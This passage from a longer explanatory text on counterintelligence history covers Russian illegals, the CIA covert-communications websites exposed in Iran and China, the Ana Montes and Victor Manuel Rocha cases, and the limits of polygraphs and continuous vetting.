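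The network looks like an expensive failure. Moscow supported the illegals for a decade or more and got no classified documents. Lazaro complained to his wife in 2002 that Moscow considered his reports worthless because he named no sources, and she suggested he put down any politician's name. In 2009 the Murphys argued with the SVR about who should own their house. The illegals' legends were also too weak for the most useful jobs, and Moscow told Cynthia Murphy not to seek a government post because her documents might not survive a check.

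Figliuzzi disagreed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spies were succeeding, FBI official says* (2011), he argued that the illegals were more dangerous than most people believed. Moscow had told the Murphys in 2009 that their education, bank accounts, car and house all served one goal, to build ties in policymaking circles. An illegal on such an assignment can be useful without stealing documents, because he can look for people who have access, or soon will, and help the SVR recruit them. By that measure, Cynthia Murphy's contacts were starting to look useful just as the FBI arrested her.

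Figliuzzi had an interest in making his own investigation look important. But the lack of stolen secrets is also weak evidence against his view, because the FBI was steering Heathfield away from people who had them. We don't know what the illegals would have achieved if nobody had been watching. The more than 1,000 pages of files the FBI released don't settle the question either. ABC News' *FBI Russian Spy Videos Released* (2011) describes them as highly redacted.

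### Illegals exposed since 2022

In December 2022 Slovenian police arrested a couple in Ljubljana who posed as Argentines. She ran an online art gallery and he ran a small technology company. According to press reports, a tip from a foreign intelligence service led to the arrests. In July 2024 the couple, whose real names were Anna Dultseva and Artem Dultsev, admitted spying, and the next day they went to Russia in a prisoner exchange.

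Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer, posed as a Brazilian called Viktor Muller Ferreira. In April 2022 he flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. The Dutch refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil, where a court imprisoned him for using false documents. The Dutch intelligence service announced the case that June without explaining how it had identified him.

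The New York Times reported in 2025 that the CIA had alerted the Brazilian police to Cherkasov. The police found that he had an authentic birth certificate but had left no trace of a childhood in Brazil. They then searched official records for other adults who seemed to have no earlier history, and eventually identified at least nine Russian officers with Brazilian identities.

The American legends had similar flaws. Philadelphia had no record of the number on Richard Murphy's birth certificate, and a Canadian death notice from 2005 mentioned that the real Donald Heathfield was dead. (At most five of the ten had taken dead people's identities, since only seven used false names and an FBI officer told CBS News that both Murphys' identities were invented. The Los Angeles Times reports six.) But the FBI made these checks on people it already suspected. In Brazil, one tip gave the police a pattern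 to look for, which they used to find officers nobody had named.

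## CIA sources lost in Iran and China

Between about 2009 and 2013 the CIA lost dozens of sources in Iran and China. Iranian investigators, and perhaps Chinese ones, seem to have used what they knew of some websites the CIA had built to carry secret messages to work out what the others would look like. The Brazilian police had done much the same when they used one exposed Russian to work out what other false identities would look like.

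Nearly all public knowledge of the losses comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times first reported the losses in China in May 2017, citing ten current and former officials, according to DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017). In November 2018 Yahoo News reported, citing 11 former officials, that the trouble had begun in Iran and spread. For Reuters, Schectman and Sharafedin (2022) interviewed six Iranians who had been imprisoned for spying, and had two independent specialists examine one of the CIA's old websites. One of the specialists worked for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which published its own findings the same day as the Reuters report.

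Very little of this is official. The CIA declined to discuss the losses with Reuters, saying only that it takes its duty to protect sources very seriously. Unnamed American officials confirmed a breach to ABC News, according to *US National Whistleblower Day* (2021), a blog post by Intel Today. The post also mentions Iran's 2011 announcement that it had broken up a ring of 30 CIA spies. That number comes from Iran, which had the same reason to exaggerate as Cuba did in 1987.

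### The football website

Gholamreza Hosseini was an industrial engineer whose company advised on electricity supply. In 2007 he wrote to the CIA through the contact page of its public website and offered information about Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. He told Reuters that he met his handlers seven times over the next three years, in Dubai, Thailand and Malaysia. In August 2008 one of them showed him Iraniangoals.com, a plain Persian-language site with football news. Typing a password into its search bar opened a window for exchanging messages with the CIA.

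Iranian officers stopped him at Tehran's airport in late 2010, as he was leaving to meet his handlers in Bangkok. He chewed and swallowed a memory card, but his interrogators already seemed to know things he had never told anyone. He spent almost ten years in prison.

Reuters checked his career against company records and saw photographs of passport stamps from most of his trips. It could not confirm that he had worked at Natanz, and no American official would say whether he had been a source. The evidence for the website is better, because an internet archive still held a copy and four former officials confirmed that the CIA had used such a system.

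The hidden window was easy to find because anyone could right-click on the page and read its code, which contained the words "message" and "compose" and labelled the search bar "password".

### From one site to the rest

The CIA gave each site to only one source, so that one arrest would not expose the others, according to two of its former officers. But it had produced the sites in bulk, and they resembled one another in ways that a random collection of hobby pages would not:

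- They used similar code to load the messaging software.
- The CIA had often bought space for them by the dozen from the same providers, so many had consecutive IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet).
- Apparently fictitious American companies had registered some of these blocks of addresses.
- A few had almost the same name. While Hosseini was using Iraniangoals.com, there was also an Iraniangoalkicks.com, built for somebody else.

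An investigator who knew one site could therefore look at its neighbours, keep those with the same code, and repeat the process for each site they found. Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018) summarises the Yahoo report, in which former officials said that Iran had used Google to identify the sites. The Iranians presumably searched for features the sites had in common.

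Citizen Lab started with only Hosseini's site and used archived pages and old records of internet addresses to identify 885 websites in at least 29 languages, apparently aimed at 36 or more countries (*Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications*, 2022). Most had been active at some time between 2004 and 2013. Reuters counted more than 350, at least two dozen of which seemed to be for sources in Iran.

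Citizen Lab thinks that a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was running. That seems fair, since its own researchers mapped it about nine years later from what remained. But their work shows only that the method was possible. The evidence that Iran used it still comes from the former officials Yahoo cited.

A security service can use metadata to identify the people who visit a list of websites, much as the Italians used phone logs in Milan. Internet providers can see which of their customers connect to which addresses, and a government with power over the providers can search old records or wait for the next visit. This would produce far too many names for a popular news site, but only a very short list for a site made for one source, because it has few other readers. A stranger might come across the site once but would have little reason to keep returning to outdated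 football news.

Citizen Lab also linked some of the sites to people who may have worked for US intelligence, several of whom were living abroad in 2022. It therefore did not publish its full method.

### The other Iranians

Of the six men, only Hosseini said the CIA had given him the flawed messaging tool. Iran convicted all six between 2009 and 2015, and they served five to ten years. Ordinary contact with American officials seems to have exposed at least two of the other five.

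Mohammad Aghaei, a former member of the Basij, a pro-government militia, walked into the American consulate in Istanbul in 2011. He hoped the CIA would support a dissident he knew. A CIA officer instead asked him to use his relatives in the security services to learn the names and addresses of commanders in the Quds Force, which operates abroad. She gave him $2,000 for travel and no way to contact her except to come back. He returned a few months later, and Iran arrested him in December. An interrogator told him, "We know you have had meetings at the consulate." A former official told Reuters that the CIA had learned a year earlier, from intercepted phone calls, that the Iranians were watching the building.

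The second man ran a travel agency and had won the right to apply for an American residence permit. In 2011 a supposed consular officer in Abu Dhabi gradually turned his immigration interviews to Iran's aviation and defence industries. The travel agent says he broke off contact when he saw the danger, but Iran arrested him in 2015. He refused his interrogators' request to become a double agent, and a court sentenced him to ten years. Reuters could not confirm his meetings or Aghaei's, though five former officials said the CIA recruited visa applicants this way.

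The cases of six men who survived and agreed to talk suggest that Iran had ways to detect sources besides the websites, including the old method of watching the building that a walk-in has to enter. These cases can't show what share of Iran's arrests began with the websites.

### Three explanations for China

The CIA realised at the end of 2010 that it was losing sources in China, and the losses continued through 2012. In PBS News Hour's *How a crippling intelligence loss led the CIA on a mole hunt*, Adam Goldman, one of the New York Times reporters on the story, said 18 to 20 people had been killed or imprisoned. His newspaper had reported at least a dozen deaths. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) quoted former officials who said China had executed about 30 people. The figures cover different groups, because Goldman's includes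 prisoners and Foreign Policy's includes people close to the sources.

A joint FBI-CIA task force considered three causes: a mole, careless meetings between sources and handlers, and a compromised communications system.

The suspected mole was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had served in Beijing and left the CIA in 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*, two Chinese intelligence officers offered Lee $100,000 in April 2010 and promised to take care of him for life. Large cash deposits began to appear in his bank account in May, and the CIA's losses began later that year. In August 2012 the FBI searched his hotel room in Honolulu and found notebooks containing the true names of sources and the places where they met their handlers.

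The dates and the notebooks make a strong case for suspecting Lee, but they don't explain all the losses. His notes mostly concerned work he had done before 2004, and investigators could show that he had known about some of the dead, but not all. *Alleged CIA China turncoat Lee may have compromised U.S. Russia spies too* (Winter, Dilanian and colleagues, 2018) cites an official who said that no single officer had access to every source. Foreign Policy's sources said compartmentalization would have kept all the CIA sources' identities from Lee, which is hard to reconcile with the names in his notebooks.

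The government also never proved in court that Lee had given China any source's name. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to deliver defence information and was sentenced to 19 years in prison. Prosecutors said China had paid him more than $840,000, while his lawyers said nobody had shown that the money came from China or that he had delivered any secrets, according to Associated Press' *Ex-CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee gets 19 years in prison*. The Justice Department's announcement of the sentence did not mention the lost sources.

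The communications explanation involves two systems. Because a new source may turn out to be a double agent, as so many did in Cuba, the CIA first gave recruits an interim system whose loss it could tolerate, and gave vetted sources a different one. The two shared some code but were supposed to have no connection. According to Foreign Policy's sources, a technical error joined them, and tests by the FBI and the National Security Agency confirmed that an expert with access to the interim system could reach the main one. Investigators also found digital links from the communications system to the US government, some of them to the CIA's own website. The two systems may have been connected for only a few months.

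The losses Lee could not have caused may have been the work of another mole rather than the fault of the system. In 1988 the CIA similarly had six Soviet cases that Edward Howard could not have betrayed, and the cause turned out to be Aldrich Ames. A former official warned in The Washington Times (2018) against making Lee a scapegoat and assuming the problem was solved. The newspaper's sources thought there might have been other penetrations of American intelligence.

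Two pieces of evidence point more directly to the system. The tests showed the break-in was possible. According to a former official quoted by Winter and colleagues, Russian intelligence officers also came back from a joint training session with the Chinese saying they had got good information about the CIA's secret communications. Some CIA sources in Russia disappeared at about that time. The story is second-hand, but a mole who had only sold names would not explain it.

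The system cannot explain every loss either, because some of the people China identified did not actively use it. Careless meetings could explain those losses, since once the Chinese knew one source, they could follow him to his handler and then watch whom else the handler met. The task force blamed a combination of events, which fits the evidence better than any one cause. Foreign Policy describes one possible combination, in which Lee's information could have led China to a source whose computer then gave it access to the system. Nobody has publicly confirmed this account.

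Lee's case also took years to go from suspicion to arrest. The CIA lured him back to the United States in 2012 by offering him a contract. After finding the notebooks, the FBI let him leave because it hoped to learn more about his contacts and feared that charging him would alert China. It arrested him in January 2018. At first prosecutors charged him only with keeping classified information, and officials told NBC News they doubted he would ever face a spying charge, partly because they did not want to show their evidence in court. But in May a grand jury indicted him for conspiracy to commit espionage.

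### How a shared system defeats compartmentalization

The Brussels transmitter and William Sebold's New York office had each connected spies who should have been separate. Because the link was a place or a person, an interrogator or a camera could find it. The CIA's sources in Iran shared only a supplier. Hosseini could not have named another user of the system under any amount of pressure, because he did not know there were any, but the website he used could still have led investigators to them.

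A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a service has 24 sources, and its rival has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one in a given year. If the sources have nothing in common, the service should expect to lose about one of them a year, and it will almost never lose them all. Now suppose that finding one source means finding everybody. The chance of losing all 24 in a year is then the chance that the rival finds at least one:

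1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The expected loss rises from 1.2 sources a year to 17. Every new recruit also adds to the danger for those already using the system, since he is one more person through whom the rival might discover it. (The 5 per cent is invented, and the real risk would be lower, because an investigator who finds a site may still fail to identify its user.)

The CIA knew that shared systems were risky. Former officers told Reuters that it gave its most valued sources custom communication tools and used the mass-produced websites for people it had not fully vetted or whose access was limited. This would have limited the damage in Iran to less valuable sources such as Hosseini. In China the precaution seems to have failed because the system for untested recruits provided a way into the one for trusted sources. Storing each source's name separately would not have fixed that.

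After the losses the agency temporarily stopped recruiting and running sources in China, and its officers there later went back to older methods, including meeting sources in person. A discovered meeting does not expose sources in other cities the way shared software can, but the Chinese security service can follow people to meetings, and careless meetings were already one of the suspected causes of the losses.

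### John Reidy's warning

John Reidy, a CIA contractor from 2005 until January 2009, says he told the agency about the problem years earlier. His job included helping to identify possible sources and run existing ones. *Appeal of John A. Reidy* (Reidy, 2014), his heavily redacted complaint to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, describes conflicting reports and sources who suddenly stopped communicating for no apparent reason. He writes that in 2007 he discovered that the CIA's operations had been compromised. He sent cables describing the threat and made at least 25 recommendations. He says the part of the agency that controlled the operations adopted none of them because it did not want to admit that its own officers and platforms were at fault.

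Reidy lost his subcontract soon afterwards. In 2010 former colleagues told him that the disaster he had predicted had happened and that more than 70 per cent of "our operations" were compromised. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Brief* (2018) quotes Yahoo's figure of nearly 70 per cent and applies it to operations worldwide. In the appeal, however, Reidy is repeating what others told him, and the figure seems to describe the office where he had worked.

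In November 2011 Reidy, by then working for another CIA contractor, told his managers that the House intelligence committee wanted to speak to him. They dismissed him on the next working day, saying that his ownership of a company was a conflict of interest. Later that month he testified to the committee for about three hours. The CIA's inspector general found that the employer had already been discussing dismissing him for other reasons. Reidy appealed in October 2014, and the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies sent the case back to the CIA because the agency had not supplied the necessary documents. His lawyer said in Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases* that the CIA's inspector general had still not responded by July 2015.

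The appeal does not prove that Reidy had found the flaw that Iran later used. The CIA removed every passage that would identify the system, and the connection to the websites comes from Yahoo's reporting. Reidy was also in a bitter dispute with the agency over contracts, and he wrote the appeal without a lawyer. But he says his warnings are in cables and emails in the CIA's files, which an investigator with access could easily check. According to Reuters, the agency did not fully understand that its messaging system had been compromised until 2013, about six years after the date Reidy gives for his discovery.

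## Ana Montes: long-running spies, security vetting and the polygraph

Cuba, whose double agents had fooled the CIA for years, also had a mole in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign armed forces for the US military. Ana Montes spied for Cuba the whole time she worked there, from September 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She passed every security check DIA gave her, including a polygraph. The fullest public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The inspector general's staff interviewed 78 officials and Montes, though much of the published text is blacked out.

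### An analyst who took nothing home

In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department who had recently finished her graduate courses at Johns Hopkins University. She was angry about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student asked her to translate some news articles for friends. At dinner in New York that December, Montes met the person who wanted the translations, a Cuban intelligence officer, and agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague.

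Montes joined DIA six months later. She always insisted that applying there was her own idea, but her lawyer told prosecutors during plea negotiations that the Cubans had chosen the agency and helped with her application.

DIA's guards searched bags at random, but they would have found nothing in Montes's. She memorised what she read, typed it up at home and gave her handlers encrypted disks, according to Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020). At work she searched the computer system only for subjects her job covered, so her searches would have looked normal to anyone who checked, unlike Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name.

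Her finances would not have helped investigators either. She owned one modest flat, and a senior official told The Washington Times (2003) that the Cubans paid for her travel and a laptop and gave her little else. The Cuban service generally recruited people through their beliefs instead of with money, so looking for unexplained wealth was a poor way to find its sources.

John Walker's relatives exposed him, and some of Montes's were unusually well placed to notice a spy. The Cipher Brief reports that her brother and sister both worked for the FBI and that a former boyfriend was a Pentagon intelligence officer who specialised in Cuba. But she lived alone and told them nothing. The classmate who had introduced her to the Cubans knew she was spying and had come along to at least two early meetings. In about 1988 Montes fell out with a close friend who also worked for Cuba, apparently the same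 woman. The Cubans made an effort to reassure Montes afterwards, and the friend seems never to have reported her.

### Four background checks

Investigators examined Montes's background four times. When she joined the Justice Department in 1980, before she began spying, the FBI checked her background and found only praise.

The second check began after she had started at DIA, and the agency gave her access to its most sensitive intelligence before the check was complete. In 1986 investigators found that she had claimed a master's degree that the university had not yet granted because she owed it money. Somebody also told them that her opposition to American policy in Nicaragua made her disloyal. She replied that citizens had the right to disagree with their government. DIA officials could not agree whether the false claim was a matter for the security office or the personnel office, and she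 kept her job.

In her third security check, in 1991, Montes volunteered that she had lied on her original application about something in her past, apparently drug use. She had dated it to 1979, before she worked for the government, but it happened in 1982. A reviewer noted that she seemed to "twist the truth" to suit herself. The review still recommended no action, because the lie was six years old. A few months later Montes requested her security file under privacy law, as any employee could. DIA released it, and she photographed the reports and gave them to the Cubans.

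The fourth check ended in March 1997 and raised no concerns.

Many loyal employees have exaggerated a qualification or hidden a youthful mistake, and DIA could not have dismissed all of them. Montes's false degree, her corrected lie and her interest in her own file are easier to see as warnings in hindsight. Background checks work much better on people with worse records. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, who photographed secret documents for Germany in 1943 and 1944. He had been to prison, the Turks had warned the British that he was unreliable, and a German diplomat had already dismissed him on suspicion of spying. A few telephone calls would probably have kept him out of the embassy. Montes had no such record, and her politics were common among her classmates.

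### The colleague who was right

On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two light aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. Montes had arranged for American officials to meet representatives of a Washington research group, some of whose guests had just returned from Cuba, on the previous day. The day after the shootdown, the research group told the press that the United States shared the blame.

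A DIA colleague thought these events fitted together too neatly to be a coincidence. He suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged them to influence American opinion, and that Montes had helped. He had also heard that she took a phone call while on emergency duty at the Pentagon that Sunday, became agitated and went home at eight, two hours early. (She later said she had been exhausted.) He reported his concerns in April.

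A DIA investigator interviewed Montes on 13 November, seven months later. At first she thought the interview was part of her routine security check. When she realised that it concerned the shootdown, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. The investigator then questioned other people who knew about the meeting, and they confirmed her account. He could not substantiate the allegation and filed it away.

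The investigator had done roughly what he should do with a report like this. But he could check only the events the colleague had described, and Montes could explain those truthfully. Her answers about the meeting didn't show whether she spent her weekends with Cuban officers. Nothing suggests that he followed her, and a vague suspicion about one meeting would hardly have persuaded a court to let him tap her telephone.

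Meanwhile, her career prospered. George Tenet, then second in command of American intelligence, gave her a certificate for her work on Cuba.

### Fitting a name to the fragments

The FBI knew by 1998 at the latest that Cuba had a source somewhere in the US government. One of its best clues was that this person had travelled to Guantanamo, the American naval base in Cuba. Investigators looked for passenger records, but the military air command routinely destroyed its records after six months, and the search produced no leads.

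Investigators at first thought the source most likely worked for the CIA, as they did in the Hanssen case. An FBI supervisor later said that his team was working methodically through a list of possible leads and had not yet reached the Defense Department. Searching there would have been hard anyway. When the FBI asked about a similar problem in 1995, it was surprised to learn that the department had no central database of its own people, so nobody could produce a list of everyone there with access.

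Spyscape's *Ana Montes*, which draws on a book by the journalist Jim Popkin, reports that the search began to progress again after a National Security Agency analyst, frustrated with the FBI's lack of progress, went around the bureau and told DIA about the case. The investigator who had interviewed Montes in 1996 then heard about an unidentified Cuban source and remembered her. By September 2000 he and his colleagues were concentrating on her, and on 13 October they explained to the FBI how well she fitted the clues.

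DIA had no written procedure for handling suspected espionage, so its investigators tried to persuade the FBI's Washington office informally instead of sending FBI headquarters a formal referral. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General thought this may have delayed the identification of Montes. It also found at least 11 examples of officials failing to share information because of what it called management indifference.

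The FBI settled the matter with another clue, which was that the source had bought a particular computer in 1996 from an unidentified shop in Alexandria, Virginia. According to CNN (2016), an FBI investigator found the shop's original record, and it led to Montes. The FBI could still use this clue four years later because the shop had kept its records, which it did for longer than the air force kept its passenger lists.

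It is still unclear how the FBI got the fragments. When its officers interviewed Montes, they told her that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given them information about her. That may have been true, or they may have said it to get her to talk. The National Security Agency's part in the case suggests that the fragments came from intercepted messages instead, though they could have come from both.

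After October 2000, the FBI watched Montes walk to payphones around Washington and call pagers in New York that it had already linked to Cuban espionage, which showed that she was still active. Searchers found a shortwave radio in her flat. A freeze on outside postings kept her from moving to the National Intelligence Council, where she would have been at the centre of American strategic analysis.

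The case could easily have leaked. At least 85 Defense Department employees knew about it. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the head of the FBI's Cuba unit had also described it to a trusted colleague, Robert Hanssen. If Hanssen told Moscow before his arrest in February 2001, either Moscow did not tell Havana or Havana did not act on it. Montes noticed people following her in the week before her own arrest, but she stayed because, she said, she could not give up on the people she was helping.

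The FBI wanted to wait in the hope that Montes would lead it to others. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made that impossible. Montes had just joined a team that would assess the bombing of Afghanistan, and DIA's director wanted her gone before the bombing started. The FBI arrested her on 21 September. She pleaded guilty the following March, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023. One Defense Department official said that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

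### Victor Manuel Rocha

That December the FBI arrested a man who had apparently worked for Cuba more than twice as long as Montes. Victor Manuel Rocha, a Colombian-born American, joined the State Department in 1981, and prosecutors said he was already a Cuban source by then. He served on the National Security Council staff, at the American mission in Havana and as ambassador to Bolivia. After retiring from the State Department, he advised the US military command responsible for Latin America.

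In November 2022 an FBI officer posing as a representative of Cuban intelligence messaged Rocha. The officer secretly recorded him when they met three times in Miami, where Rocha described decades of work for Havana and called the United States "the enemy". Rocha pleaded guilty in April 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

Unlike the volunteers undercover officers usually catch, Rocha had dealt with a real intelligence service for some 40 years. He still accepted a stranger's word, perhaps because he had apparently gone several years without a meeting. The FBI has said only that it had received information about him before it sent the message. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that a former CIA operative had passed on a Cuban defector's warning about Rocha as early as 2006, and that nobody took it seriously.

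Rocha, like Montes, seems to have acted from conviction. He held security clearances for most of his career, so he must have passed several background investigations like hers. Both were already working for Cuba when Florentino Aspillaga defected in 1987 and exposed many of its double agents, but his defection did not lead to either arrest.

### How long spies last

Herbig collected 209 cases of Americans who committed espionage or related offences and grouped them by the period in which they began. The table shows how long the cases lasted.

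| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than one year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| One to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell by half. Herbig calls this a heartening finding for counterespionage, but there are two reasons to find it less encouraging.

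Most of the change in the 1980s came from people who never passed any information. Herbig attributes it to young enlisted servicemen who tried to sell secrets for quick money and usually failed. Among those who did pass information, 25 of 62 in the earliest group (40 per cent) lasted five years, as did 19 of 45 in the 1980s group (42 per cent). Either the FBI had become better at stopping beginners or the beginners had become worse, but spies who managed to pass information lasted about as long as before.

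The later fall, to 12 of 48 (25 per cent), looks more like real progress, but it may be partly an illusion, because more long-lasting spies are probably missing from the most recent group than from the earlier ones. A person who began in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, when the data end. Someone who began in 2000 and is still spying isn't in the table, and will enter it as a long-running case only if the authorities find him. Rocha, for example, was absent from Herbig's list in 2017 because nobody had caught him. Adding him now would put one more person in the bottom row for a period that ended more than three decades ago. It will take many years to find out how much of the fall is real.

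The same figures give a rough idea of the risk a spy runs each year. Suppose that everyone who has started passing information has the same chance *p* of being caught in any year. The share still active after five years is then (1 − *p*)⁵. For the earliest group:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 25/62 ≈ 0.40, so *p* ≈ 0.17

If 17 per cent of spies were caught each year, about 5 per cent would last as long as Montes did at DIA. About one in 50 would last 22 years, as Hanssen did if his breaks are included, and fewer than one in a thousand would last 40 years, as Rocha did.

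That rate is almost certainly too high, because the list omits spies who were never caught. Nobody knows how many there were, but suppose, as an invented figure, that another 62 Americans spied for more than five years in the same period and were never caught. Then 87 of 124 would have lasted five years, and the yearly risk would be about 7 per cent. Roughly one spy in three would then last 16 years, so Montes would not be unusual. The 17 per cent also includes people who stopped by choice and whom the authorities identified only later.

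The risk also changes over time. In the earliest group, 14 of the 62, or 23 per cent, lasted less than a year. After the first year, the rest dropped out at about 15 per cent a year. Careless people are probably caught first, which leaves those who are harder to catch.

### What a polygraph can pick out

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. DIA's examiners asked whether the employee had ever spied, given classified material to anyone unauthorised or had unauthorised contact with foreign officials, and whether they knew of anyone else who had. The examiner checks whether the person reacts more strongly to these questions than to comparison questions. But the machine detects arousal, which an honest person may feel when accused of treason and a practised liar may not.

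Montes took DIA's polygraph test in March 1994, when she had been spying for nine years. Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator on her case, wrote that she passed it "seemingly with flying colors" (quoted in *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, a post on a website that campaigns against the polygraph). *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (Johnson, 2002) reported that her lawyer also confirmed she had passed. Aldrich Ames had already passed two polygraph tests.

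Individual failures like these don't show how well the polygraph works overall, since even a useful test will miss some people. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the wider question in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the council thought likely in real screening. The agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing the test.

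| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Threshold set to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the first threshold, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. The agency would have to investigate a sixth of its staff to find eight spies, and would still miss the other two. The second threshold produces a manageable 41 failures, but eight of the ten spies pass and return to work with that result on file.

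Most of the difficulty comes from the rarity of spies. The example understates this difficulty by assuming one spy per 1,000 employees, when Taylor and Snow estimated fewer than one in 100,000. With ten spies among a million employees, the test at the first threshold would fail about 160,000 innocent people to catch the same eight spies. A test can do much better when investigators use it on a few suspects in a known crime, since one of them may well be guilty and the questions can be specific. The council found that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth in that setting at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. It concluded that they were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

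Agencies also argue that the polygraph deters spies and prompts admissions, whether or not examiners read the charts correctly. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, four Americans who spied in the 1980s would never have applied for a job that required a polygraph, because they feared it would expose them. When Montes applied to DIA in 1985, she knew that it, unlike the CIA, did not test applicants. The CIA's medical office claimed that full polygraph examinations screened out 50 to 75 per cent of the agency's most troubled applicants. Agencies also save the cost of a background investigation when an applicant confesses to something disqualifying.

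This is probably partly true, though the evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the four, Ronald Pelton, offered the National Security Agency's secrets to the Soviets only after he had left the agency. Troubled applicants aren't necessarily spies, so the CIA's figure doesn't show whether the test has ever kept a spy out. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs could deter people and draw admissions, but noted that both effects depend on people believing the test works. That belief is harder to maintain each time a spy is widely reported to have passed.

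The damage done when a spy passes is easier to see. A passed test helped put the inquiry into Ames on hold, and Montes had passed hers two years before her colleague reported her. The review of her case nevertheless recommended that DIA test every applicant for a job with access to Top Secret material, and that examiners learn to recognise attempts to beat the polygraph. Montes's plea agreement also required her to accept polygraph tests, so that the government could check whether she was telling the truth about her spying.

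### Watching employees all the time

For most of Montes's career, the government investigated an employee's background once every five years and learned little between checks. The United States has since replaced these periodic checks with continuous vetting. Computers regularly check the names of the more than three million people with clearances against criminal, financial, travel and terrorism records. An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether it concerns the right person and whether it matters. The Defense Department finished enrolling its own cleared staff in 2021, but the new computer system meant to support continuous vetting has been delayed by years.

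President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes in 2011, after an Army analyst gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Under these programmes, agencies record what employees do on classified networks and look for unusual patterns, such as large downloads or searches unrelated to a person's job. They are also supposed to combine reports from supervisors, security offices and personnel departments, which had stayed separate in Montes's case.

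These systems should be good at finding people who are in financial trouble, have recently been arrested or copy documents in bulk. The successes that the Defense Department has publicised include arrests for violent crimes that it might otherwise have learned about only years later. An employer needs to know about violent employees whether or not anyone has recruited them, but these cases are little evidence that the systems can find spies.

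No official count lets outsiders compare the number of spies found with the number of innocent people flagged. As with the polygraph, the number of innocent people must be far larger because spies are so rare. If one loyal employee in 1,000 did something each year that looked suspicious enough to investigate, three million people would produce 3,000 false alarms, against at most 30 spies at Taylor and Snow's rate. Analysts reading the alerts would learn to expect an innocent explanation.

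Colleagues can also notice warning signs and not fully report them. In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard who had been posting classified documents to an online chat group. An Air Force inquiry found that people in his unit had repeatedly seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need. Some had warned him to stop, and a few deliberately kept the full details from security officials. Clyde Conrad was an American sergeant who sold NATO's war plans to Hungary in the 1970s and 1980s. Camp reports that he showed off gold coins and tried to interest at least four colleagues in an illegal money-making scheme, and that none of them reported it.

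Montes would have been hard to detect even under the current system. She had no arrests, sudden wealth or unusual searches, and she memorised the secrets she passed on. Investigators who put together her false degree, the lie she later corrected and her colleague's report might have examined her more closely, but they would also have had to examine everyone else with three such entries in 11 years.

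In May 2025 prosecutors charged another DIA employee, Nathan Laatsch, with trying to give classified information to a friendly foreign government. Laatsch was a computer specialist in the agency's insider-threat division, so he knew its monitoring from the inside. Prosecutors said he copied the information by hand onto notepaper at his desk over several days and carried it out of the building. The FBI was already watching him by then because of a tip about an email in which he had offered the secrets.

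## Company insiders: GE Aviation, Google and Rippling

Companies also have secrets that foreign states and competitors want, but no intelligence service to find out who is taking them. A company can't recruit a source in Beijing or tap an employee's home telephone, but it can record most of what happens on its own computers, as government agencies now do under their insider-threat programmes.

### An invitation to Nanjing

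In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio, received an invitation on LinkedIn to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. He specialised in jet engine fan blades made of composite materials. No other company had managed to copy GE's design, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Zheng warned his host that he could not share GE's secrets, but he did not tell GE about the invitation.

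Before he left, he downloaded five restricted training documents to his own computer without permission, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024). WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, reports that he later told the FBI a university employee had plugged a USB drive into that computer because the presentation would not work with the projector. After the talk he received $3,500, which he understood came from Qu Hui, a science official he had met there. Qu Hui was really Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) whose job was to obtain foreign aviation technology.

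The FBI won't say exactly how it learned of Xu. SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026) reports that American officials found Zheng carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way home. The lead does not seem to have come from GE's records.

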